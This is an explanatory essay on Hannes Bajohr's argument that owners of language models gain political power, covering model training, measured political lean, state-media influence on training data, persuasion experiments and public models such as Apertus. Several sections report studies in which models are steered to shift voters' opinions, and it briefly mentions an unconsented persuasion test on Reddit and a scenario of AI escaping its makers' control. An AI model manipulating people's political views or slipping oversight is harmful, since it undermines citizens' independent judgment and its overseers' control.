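# Hannes Bajohr's argument that whoever controls language models controls politics

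## What did Bajohr argue in 2023?

In April 2023 the German literary scholar and philosopher Hannes Bajohr published a short essay titled "Whoever Controls Language Models Controls Politics". He argued that citizens will increasingly form their political opinions through large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that a few private companies decide which picture of society those programs present. This private ownership worried him more than the prospect of machines turning against people. He wanted the technology under public control, with expropriation as the last resort.

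### The technology and the moment

A large language model is a program that a developer has trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer other text. During training, the program repeatedly receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training software then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. To answer a question, the program computes these probabilities, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Bajohr (2024), in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*, borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Someone who asks a model for the first person to walk on the Moon gets "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow, given the text the model was trained on, and not because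 the program looks the name up in a table of facts.

The choice of training text therefore matters. Developers have relied heavily on Wikipedia, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025). A model can also pick up a political leaning that nobody at the company chose. The University of Passau's *How government control of media influences large language models* describes six studies by Margaret Roberts and her co-authors. They found that state control of the media already affects what models produce, because state-controlled news is part of the training text. They began with China.

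After this first stage, a model may continue a question with three more questions instead of answering it, so developers add a second stage, post-training, to shape how it answers and what it declines to say. Typically, workers write or compare sample answers according to the company's guidelines, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Mike Zajko, in *Autocompleting inequality*, treats this as a form of social ordering, in which the model picks up cultural dispositions from its training text and the company then contains and redirects them in the name of safety. Many companies also add standing instructions that the user never sees, and filters that catch unwanted answers before they reach the user.

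Bajohr wrote only a few months after language models had come to the general public's attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its successor model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Writers in the German press compared the technology to the printing press, electricity and the taming of fire, as the political monthly Blätter (2023) observed with some irony. Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Much of the alarm that spring was about machines that might surpass people and eventually replace them.

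Like Bajohr, Michael Seemann (2023) looked elsewhere for the danger. In *Die Graphnahme der Sprache*, a talk dated 16 April 2023, he argued that language models would change the dynamics of cultural hegemony, the Marxist theorist Antonio Gramsci's term for a group's ability to make its outlook pass for common sense. He reasoned that the models offer a way to influence language, and with it the structures of meaning on which a society rests.

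### Bajohr and the text

Bajohr teaches in the German department at the University of California, Berkeley, and came to chatbots from political theory as much as from literature. He had written a study of the public sphere in the work of Hannah Arendt, for whom politics takes place where people appear before one another and speak as equals. Anyone who starts from Arendt will naturally ask who owns the place where people speak. Bajohr wrote his doctorate on Hans Blumenberg, a philosopher best known for his work on metaphor, and his theory of language. He has also translated Judith Shklar, the political theorist who based her liberalism on the fear of what the powerful can do to the weak.

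In *Artificial and Post-Artificial Texts*, a working paper dated 1 March, Bajohr (2023) asked how people will read once they can no longer be sure that a human wrote a text. For his novel *(Berlin, Miami)*, he trained two freely available language models on four contemporary novels, and he describes the result on his Bluesky account as surreal, fractured and funny. He therefore knows at first hand how far the choice of training text determines the output, and that one person can retrain a small open model. But in the 2024 article he wrote that sufficiently large models remain tied to capital interests, and that this made him apprehensive.

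The English text of the essay was online by 17 April 2023, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted it at some length in his newsletter, *Import AI 325*. The German version, published in Merkur as *Wer die Sprachmodelle beherrscht, beherrscht auch die Politik*, begins with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The workshop's organisers allowed two months to find out how machines could use language, the first goal on their list, as well as form concepts, solve problems until then reserved for people, and improve themselves. Bajohr comments that the world of AI has thought in both grand and simple terms from the beginning.

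The essay came out in January 2024 as the seven-page closing chapter of Training the Archive, a volume from a research project on machine learning in museum collections. Francis Hunger, one of the editors, announced it as one of four new essays, although the English text had been online for about nine months. Bajohr cites the chapter, so "Bajohr 2024" in later scholarship may well refer to an argument he first made in the spring of 2023.

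### The argument in five steps

Bajohr's reasoning can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion. The quoted words are his, as Clark reproduces them.

1. Language models carry the norms of the people who make them. This is reconstruction, and close to a sentence of Clark's own. The nearest words of Bajohr's are "the social vision that language models articulate", which presuppose that there is such a vision.
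2. Citizens will form their political opinions through these models. Here the wording is Bajohr's and has no hedge: the future of "political opinion-forming and deliberation" will be decided in them.
3. A small number of firms choose the social vision. Bajohr writes that the decisions are "in the hands of a few companies".
4. Those firms stand outside democratic control and are "accountable to no one but their shareholders". This too is Bajohr's wording.
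5. A public function is therefore in private hands. Bajohr speaks of "the privatization of language technologies as the future site of political public spheres" and calls it a looming "democratic disaster". The term "public function", and the "therefore", are reconstruction.

The argument needs both the claim about norms and the claim about use. If models had no lean, it would matter much less who owned them, and if citizens used them only for tasks such as fixing spreadsheets, a lean would do little political harm. The forecast about use was the boldest part in April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old, but there were reasons to take it seriously. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that democratic deliberation and decision-making involve producing and analysing language at several stages, so a machine that does both can enter at any of them. Bajohr gave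 a second reason in a 2024 article, where he wrote that the models spread more through economic integration than through technical prowess, because other companies pay OpenAI or Anthropic for a licence and build the model into their own software. A person can therefore read text from one firm's model in many places without opening a chatbot.

The line about shareholders is too strong if taken literally. AI companies answer to courts and regulators like any other business, and in April 2023 a non-profit's board formally controlled OpenAI. But a weaker premise is true and is enough for Bajohr's argument. Voters had no say in the post-training guidelines and could not dismiss the people who wrote them.

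Bajohr contrasted this with what he called "the technical catastrophe of malicious computers", in which a system acquires aims its makers did not want and they lose control of it. In his own scenario, the harm comes from the companies keeping control. People with either worry may object to private ownership. In the same month, the investor Ian Hogarth, whose *Financial Times* article Clark discusses in the same issue, also attacked a race among a few unsupervised companies, but he feared that they would build something they could not handle. The two fears can conflict, because better methods for making a model do what its developer wants reduce the risk of runaway machines but also give the developer finer control over what the model tells people about politics.

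### A question about rent

In an interview on ChatGPT's third anniversary, Christian Katzenbach, a media researcher in Bremen, asked who decides what such systems say about controversial topics, and how much the political views of founders and developers influence the answers (ZeMKI, *Christian Katzenbach on ChatGPT and rule-based control of AI*, 2025). A hypothetical case shows where those decisions are made. A city is about to vote on a proposal to cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent, and a tenant asks a chatbot to explain it.

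Developers first choose the training text, and this choice can have political effects. Economists, for example, have written a great deal about rent control, much of it sceptical about its effect on housing supply. Tenants' groups make much of their case in meetings and leaflets that never reach a training set. A developer who gives extra weight to academic writing as a mark of quality therefore also gives extra weight to one side of this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

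Then the company has to decide how to classify the question. If its post-training guidelines classify rent control as a matter on which experts largely agree, the workers who grade sample answers will prefer one that opens with the warning about supply. If the guidelines classify it as a contested political issue, the graders will prefer an answer that gives equal space to arguments for and against. A company could defend either policy in good faith, but each would leave the tenant with a different impression of the proposal. The company may also train the model to say as little as possible, and it has a commercial motive to do so if it fears public controversy.

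Smaller choices follow, such as whether the "cost" of the present situation includes the families who move away when rents rise, and which sites the chatbot searches if it searches the web. The tenant may also be using the help window of a property website that has licensed the model and added its own instructions, rather than the developer's own chatbot.

The case is a useful test of Bajohr's premises because every sentence in every version of the answer could be true, and the influence he had in mind does not depend on lies or a conspiracy. An obvious objection is that editors of privately owned newspapers make the same kind of choices, and democracies have lived with private newspapers for centuries. The word "privatization" also suggests that something public has become private, but presses, many broadcasters and the large social media platforms were already privately owned.

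A defender of Bajohr can reply that a newspaper's slant is public, since all its readers see the same page and a rival can attack it the next morning. The chatbot's answer appears only on the tenant's screen, and nobody compares it with the very large number of other answers shaped by the same guideline. People also write with these systems. If the tenant asks the same chatbot to draft a letter to the council, the company's choices influence both the answer the tenant reads and the letter the council receives. The reply seems sound, but it establishes only a difference of degree, and "privatization" remains a loose word for it.

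### What Bajohr added later

*On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* extends the argument in two places, both of which cite the essay. In one, Bajohr argues that the project of artificial intelligence has rested on passing off machine text as human text ever since Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether they could pass for human in a written conversation. This deception works best when the system has more information about its users than they have about it. He calls this a "technological ideology", since it rewards opacity and so disenfranchises the users. This adds to the complaint about shareholders, because users not only have no vote over the model but are also badly placed to find out how it works.

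The other passage is about language itself. Bajohr imagines a "Last Model", whose developer has used up all existing text for training. Its successors can then learn only from text that earlier models wrote. The resulting standard of language would become a binding norm, built into every writing tool and almost impossible to escape, because any new word or grammatical quirk would be too rare in the data to have an effect. Bajohr says the scenario is a deliberate exaggeration. It gives the first premise a second mechanism, because the norms come from averaging and no one needs to intend them, whereas those in the rent example came largely from a company's decisions. This version of the worry is less clearly about ownership, since a publicly owned model would average too.

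The article's main thesis also bears on politics, though Bajohr leaves this mostly implicit. He expects readers to go from assuming that a text has a human author, to doubting it, to not caring whether a person or a machine wrote it. He calls texts that reach this last stage post-artificial, and he thinks they may include whole newspaper articles. Readers who no longer ask who wrote a text have little reason to ask whose guidelines shaped it.

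### How much the title claims

Taken literally, the title means that controlling language models is enough to control politics. The German wording is just as strong, since *beherrschen* means to master or to rule, and the title translates roughly as "whoever rules the language models also rules politics". On this reading, a company that set the slant of the leading models could expect to get the laws and governments it wanted. On a weaker reading, controlling the models gives a company influence over how citizens form their opinions, and nobody can hold the company to account for how it uses that influence.

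Bajohr's wording supports the weaker reading. He writes that the models "threaten" to become a disaster, and he calls them the "future site" of public spheres, which leaves open what opinions will form there. His remedy is conditional on what AI systems might become, and the conditions grow stronger: the place where people articulate social visions, "a dominant factor in the make-up of the public sphere", or political infrastructure in their own right. Even a dominant factor is one among others. A city's rent policy, for example, depends not only on what a tenant thinks about a rent cap but also on parties, campaign money, courts, the council's budget and many people who have never asked a chatbot anything. Bajohr comes closest to the strong claim when he predicts flatly that the future of opinion-forming will be decided in language models, but this prediction is also about opinion and deliberation,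 not about who will govern.

Bajohr has kept using the slogan, though. A later Bluesky post repeated the title as a reminder and added that nobody should want Meta or any other tech giant to be the "whoever". It appeared alongside posts about an experiment that tested, without Reddit users' consent, how well language models could persuade them.

The weaker claim is enough for Bajohr's complaint. The complaint doesn't depend on a company pushing a political line today, because unaccountable power is open to objection even when unused. But the companies must actually have that power. If the models' political lean turned out to be negligible, or didn't change the views of people exposed to it, the companies would still own the technology, but there would be little political influence to control.

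## Does control of a language model give influence over political opinion?

A language model's owner can influence politics through it only if people ask it about politics, the owner can set its political lean, and its answers change what those people think. Researchers have measured each of these since 2023, but seldom in the same study, so part of the case for Bajohr's premises depends on combining results from different studies.

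### The audience

Bajohr predicted that the future of opinion-forming would be decided in language models. So far only a minority of people use them for anything political. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and roughly a quarter did so every day, but only 13% used them for news. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, and Google's Gemini by about a quarter. One in ten or fewer used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, or Anthropic's Claude.

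An even smaller group, 8% of US adults, told Pew shortly before the November 2026 midterms that they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report. That is about 20 million people, many of whom wanted to look up candidates' positions or check facts. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

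International figures are similar. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and 1% called them their main source of news. Use was higher among the youngest adults (17%) and among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). A third of those who used chatbots for news asked them whether a news source was reliable, which gives the model some influence over how people regard other media.

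The number of chatbot users probably understates how many people read language models' answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. According to the Reuters Institute, Google restricts these summaries for breaking news but shows them for background questions. A tenant who searches for "what does a rent cap do" may therefore read a model's answer without choosing to consult one.

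### Setting the lean

Most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which summarises several measurements. The lean varies by issue and between models, even those from the same company. This average is poor evidence that anyone intended it. When competing firms' models lean in a similar way, shared training text and similar post-training are more likely explanations than a common political plan.

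Deliberately steering a model is easy, though, and the simplest way is to instruct it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) drew up a politically balanced list of 707 issues and told 19 models which side to argue on each, and the models followed these instructions. Anyone can give a chatbot such an instruction for a single conversation, but a developer can put one into the standing instructions that apply to every user.

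In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention two public cases of companies intervening in their models' output. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. The Grok case shows that a change made inside a company can alter the political content of public answers, but not that the owner ordered the change. A steady preference for one way of describing rent caps would also be harder for users to notice than Google's pictures were.

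### Influence without ownership

Waight, Yang, Margaret Roberts and their co-authors conducted the six studies that the University of Passau described, on state-controlled news in training text. Their main finding concerns people outside the companies.

The researchers compared two collections of Chinese state text with CulturaX, an open training set drawn from a vast copy of the web. One collection holds 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.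 Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so the second study tested commercial models for signs that they had trained on the same text. The researchers gave versions of GPT and Claude the first ten words of twenty-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the models' training data.

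To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, a model whose parameters anyone can download and alter, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news from the same dates and topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the answers more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the researchers asked in Chinese. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

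The comparison between the three kinds of text matters because Chinese writing about China might be friendlier than English writing for reasons unconnected with the state. The size of the effect calls for more caution, because Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones do.

Commercial models showed the pattern expected from the experiment. Nine research assistants compared answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. With another language model as judge, the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o.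 A fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the government, compared with their answers in English. The researchers later reported in Good Authority that the findings held when they repeated their analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

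Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies proves their explanation on its own. The pattern across countries is a correlation. The retraining experiment shows cause and effect, but in a small model, and nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. Together, the six studies make the explanation much more plausible than any one of them could.

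The result supports Bajohr's view that models carry the outlook of powerful institutions, and it adds that they do so without showing where the outlook came from. But it is awkward for his claim about control, because China's Publicity Department influenced OpenAI's and Anthropic's products without owning either company. That influence may have been unintentional, and the researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence the models.

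The companies still have some control, since they can filter the training text or correct the answers afterwards. Waight and colleagues think a company could remove the difference between languages, but that this would only hide a symptom of the underlying influence. Bajohr's claim that a few firms choose the social vision is therefore too simple. The firms choose how far to correct a vision that comes partly from other people's writing, and a new owner who trained on the same web would begin with the same text.

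### What conversations do to opinions

In an early study, published the same year as Bajohr's essay, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one answer. Those who used the assistant argued its side more often, and their own opinions shifted in the same direction in a survey afterwards.

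In a later experiment, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the shift remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. If that explains the difference, a city's vote on rent caps may be more open to this kind of influence than a presidential race.

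The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed policy issues with a model, also found that such conversations can change political opinions. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

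The same experiments give some idea of who holds this power. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers estimate that this is more than a developer would gain by training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Post-training, the stage at which a company shapes its model's answers, therefore also has a large effect on how persuasive they are, which fits Bajohr's concern about the companies. But the researchers also took a small open-weight model, generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, and a campaign group could copy the method without owning a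 leading model.

Language models can now persuade people more effectively than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with laypeople, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of information they provide. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, that number fell to about 12 and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

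Five to ten months later, however, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In all of these conversations the researchers told the model to persuade, which limits what the results can show about Bajohr's scenario, since a company that merely shades its model's answers does something less forceful. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, came closer to that situation. They had 935 registered US voters discuss politics with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges, and did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Nearly 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support afterwards, according to the survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). That figure counts everyone who moved towards Biden, however little, so it is weaker evidence than the average shifts in the larger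 experiments. But it is the result that matters most here, because the political lean was already in the models.

Users may resist a chatbot's political slant if they know about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that language models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes evidence that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and are less resistant to unwelcome views from them. This evidence strengthens the reply to the newspaper objection, because readers can discount a newspaper's slant when they know about it.

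### From opinions to power

A shift on a survey scale does not show that an election result would change. The participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and nobody knows whether the effect would be the same in a real campaign. Conversations in the 2026 British experiments had a median length of 14 minutes, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily get people to talk for that long without paying them.

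Suppose the 8% of US adults who consulted chatbots about the 2026 elections had all used one model, and that it had argued for a single candidate and moved each of them by 3 points. Average support for that candidate among all adults would have risen by roughly 0.24 points on the 100-point scale, and about 0.08 points of that rise would have remained a month later. These assumptions are generous to the model's owner, except that they leave out people who read AI summaries in search results and count only one conversation per chatbot user. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is still unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a subject for further work.

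Competition limits any one owner's influence, because an owner's slant reaches only the people who use its model or products built on it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, and all four moved opinions on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. Several firms therefore have persuasive models, and users who dislike one firm's answers can switch to another's. Switching doesn't avoid a lean that the models share, such as the slight leftward one, but no single owner controls that lean.

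People also get news from sources other than language models. Across 48 markets, 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). In a 2025 Pew poll reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% of Americans said they turn first to a news organisation they prefer when they want to follow a breaking story, and 1% said they turn first to a chatbot.

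There is strong evidence that developers can set what a model argues for and that its arguments change what people say they think, but little evidence that this gives a model's owner political power. A small part of the change in stated opinion lasts for months. Researchers have also seen an effect on behaviour. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with a model increased the average donation per participant by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence. Giving away part of £1 is only a modest test of influence on behaviour.

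Some evidence, mainly from Potter, Lai and colleagues, suggests that a model's political lean also changes opinions when nobody mentions it. The claim that an owner's slant has shifted public opinion across a whole country, or changed an election or a law, is an inference. Hackenburg and colleagues present suppliers' power over political contests as a possibility. The evidence so far supports the weaker reading of Bajohr's title, that owners gain influence over opinion, but not the stronger reading, that they gain control of politics.

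A direct test would give random groups of ordinary users differently slanted answers for several months and then compare their opinions. Outside researchers can imitate this with volunteers, but only the company that runs a popular chatbot could do it with the real product, and it could do so without telling anyone.

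## What would public control of language models involve?

At the end of his essay, Bajohr writes that if AI systems become political infrastructure, there is much to be said for putting them under public control. The blogger Tim Boucher also quotes the next sentence, in which Bajohr gives the last resort as "horribile dictu, communization – in other words, expropriation". The Latin means "horrible to say", so Bajohr evidently knew that "communization" would sound alarming.

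Calling expropriation a last resort implies that governments should try something milder first, and "public control" can cover several things. Parliaments can regulate the companies, developers can release models that others may run and alter, or a public body can build its own model. These measures differ from one another, and from expropriation, mainly in who decides what the tenant reads about the rent cap.

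### Regulating the companies

Under regulation, the company still owns the model and writes its post-training guidelines, but it has to answer for them to someone other than its shareholders. A parliament could require companies to publish their guidelines and standing instructions, or to tell users when an experiment changes the slant of their answers. A few firms would still choose the social vision, which is Bajohr's third premise, but his fourth premise, that they stand outside democratic control, would be weaker.

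Some public control may not require new laws. *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, recommends consistently enforcing existing digital laws. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, wants rules like those for public utilities, according to Lockwood's notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*. An electricity company usually has to serve every customer on published terms. A similar rule for language models could stop a company from cutting off a critic or competitor that builds on its model. Such a rule matters if one firm's text reaches people through many other firms' products, but it would not regulate the content of that text.

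Regulating the content of answers is harder, because a regulator who demands political balance must decide whether rent control is contested or experts largely agree on it. The regulator then takes over part of the power that parliament wanted to remove from the company. Disclosure rules mostly avoid this problem. The company would still write the answer, but a newspaper or a rival could criticize the guideline behind it, as they can criticize another newspaper's slant.

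### Models that anyone can run

Users of an open-weight model can make some of the decisions themselves. The developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them, write new standing instructions or train the model further. The developer can't change those copies afterwards. Bajohr used this freedom when he retrained two small models for his novel. Where open-weight models are good enough for the job, the choice of social vision no longer belongs entirely to a few firms.

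In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies George Orwell's argument about weapons to language models. Orwell thought that tanks favour despotism because they are complex, expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". Stanley recalls that language models looked to him like tanks when ChatGPT appeared. Open weights complicate the comparison because people can download the models. Training a leading model still takes something like a tank factory, but a small model can run on a good home computer.

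Users of open-weight models still depend on the companies that train them. Tan and Vincent (2025) point out that open-source software has always relied on sponsors, employers and subsidies, and argue that this arrangement is breaking down for the largest AI models because training costs so much. If companies stop releasing their models, users can keep the old ones but have no say over new ones.

The openness is often partial, too. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), the technical report on a Swiss public model, most developers of open models publish the parameters but not the training data, and often reveal little about the data beyond its quantity. Users can therefore correct a political lean once they find it, but they can't trace where it came from. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Freies Wissen* (2025), Wikimedia Deutschland, the association that supports Wikipedia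 in Germany, sees no prospect of real openness and asks whether generative AI can be a commons at all. It also speaks of one-sided exploitation of shared knowledge.

Open weights spread control of language models among more people, but they don't give voters any control. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, and American companies have adopted some of them. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. A company that switches to a Chinese model escapes OpenAI's guidelines, but it starts from the choices of another developer that American voters can't hold to account either. The findings of Waight and colleagues on state media in training text give the company a reason to check the model's political lean. It could then retrain its copy, but a firm that wants a model for customer service has little need to test it on Chinese politics.

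*AI as commons* proposes community ownership as a way to give people a vote over language models. It calls for computing cooperatives, local registries of models, and purchasing rules that favour projects under their communities' democratic control. A tenants' association could join such a cooperative and help decide how the cooperative's model explains a rent cap. But the cooperative would need steady funding, and it would answer to its members rather than to the whole electorate.

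Openness also carries security risks. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models could help defend against cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same capabilities. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, including one tuned for political persuasion.

### The case for a public option

A "public option" is a service that government offers alongside private ones. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed one for AI in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published in June 2023, two months after Bajohr's essay. They cite the ethical lapses of Silicon Valley companies and ask whether such firms should gain more influence over people's everyday decisions. They also note that a single training run for a competitive model then required more than $100 million of computing, which few organisations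 could afford. Funding start-ups would not break the oligopoly, they argue, because start-ups rent computing and models from the large companies and often sell themselves to them. Governments can also pay such sums, so Schneier and Sanders want Congress to fund and direct a programme that builds reusable models, under political oversight and with technical experts in federal agencies.

Schneier and Sanders reject two cheaper alternatives. The government could buy or license private models, but the public could not see in detail how the models were trained or control the training. Non-profit organisations already build open models, but their donors and leaders can change course without asking anyone, and they give OpenAI as an example. A congressional task force had recommended $2.6 billion in computing and data for researchers, but they think this would largely benefit the big technology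 companies.

*AI to Aid Democracy*, another essay on Schneier's site, suggests that a public model could inform citizens, help them deliberate, summarise their views and look for common ground. Bajohr expects language models to take over similar activities, but with a public model, an elected government could change the people in charge.

Schneier and Sanders argue that the programme is affordable partly because government need not own the chips, the data centres or the finished applications. An early commenter asked whether a cloud company might then spy on the public model or manipulate it. The concern is reasonable because Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the world market for the cloud computing that developers use for AI, according to a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* warns of such dependence in computing, data and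 models, but advises against trying to build a fully public version of all three. It recommends instead that governments coordinate resources across them and strengthen fully open models.

Matteo Valleriani, a historian of science, made a narrower proposal in a letter to The Guardian in May 2025. Although his institute's summary is titled *Large Language Models That Power AI Should Be Publicly Owned* (MPIWG, 2025), the models it discusses are for scientific applications. Valleriani wants the humanities to help develop them and wants them to be free and publicly accessible, so that private companies are not their only developers. His proposal supports building public models but does not make a case for taking over existing companies, and a model for scholars would reach few of the citizens Bajohr had in mind.

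### Apertus

Switzerland has built a public model. Researchers at its two federal technical universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. EPFL's *Apertus* names as funders the supercomputing centre and the ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities and research institutes. The centre contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps supercomputer, for Apertus and for research into more specialised models. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per processor hour, 10 million hours would cost $20 million to $30 million, excluding salaries. Because the centre is public, the project did not depend on a private cloud.

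Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, using up to 4,096 processors at once. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The post-training material covers 149 languages, including Romansh, a small national language that a commercial developer has little reason to serve.

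The developers also followed stricter data rules than most. They used openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, applying opt-outs from January 2025 even to copies of the web made earlier. They removed personal information and toxic text. They also used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when adjusting the parameters so that the model can't easily memorize whole passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it prevented word-for-word recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times.

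Respecting such requests may have a political side effect. If newspapers refuse AI crawlers more often than governments and lobby groups do, a developer who honours the refusals will train on less journalism and proportionately more advocacy. Apertus's training data also includes web crawls, the kind of source in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media. A public owner can investigate these problems, but public ownership alone does not solve them. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduces biases present in large commercial systems.

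The openness is real, however. The project published its training code, data preparation scripts, tests and intermediate versions of the model. Heise's *Apertus tested* groups Apertus with Olmo and SmolLM among the few models whose developers publish practically everything. The political choices are also public. The technical report has separate sections on post-training for standard and for controversial topics, describes a classifier for ideologically sensitive material, and reproduces a "Swiss AI Charter" and the chatbot's standing instructions. A suspicious tenant could study how the developers treat a contested issue, though a journalist or a tenants' association is more likely to do so. Some private companies also publish guidelines, but outsiders can't compare them with the full training data and code.

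Apertus gives the public much more knowledge about a language model, including its rules, than a commercial product does, but only slightly more control over its content. Swiss voters elect a parliament, which elects the federal government, which appoints the ETH Board, which oversees the universities whose researchers trained Apertus. A voter who dislikes the model's answer about rent caps has very little influence through this chain. This limit is partly deliberate, since universities are supposed to be free from political direction.

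### Whether people would use it

Public models may lag so far behind commercial ones that few people use them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Swiss model Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and sometimes beat models that publish only their parameters. Those models are a modest comparison group, and Heise concluded that Apertus could not compete with the state of the art. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some users were calling it "unusable" within weeks of its launch. Version 1.5 can reason at greater length and accepts more than text, and Ibrahim describes the gap as narrowing, but weaknesses on key tasks still make it hard for Apertus to compete.

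The model had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of its audience, because one developer may download a model many times and one copy may serve thousands of people. Most known uses have little to do with politics. For example, an adapted version powers in-house translation in the canton of Ticino, according to the Swiss AI Initiative.

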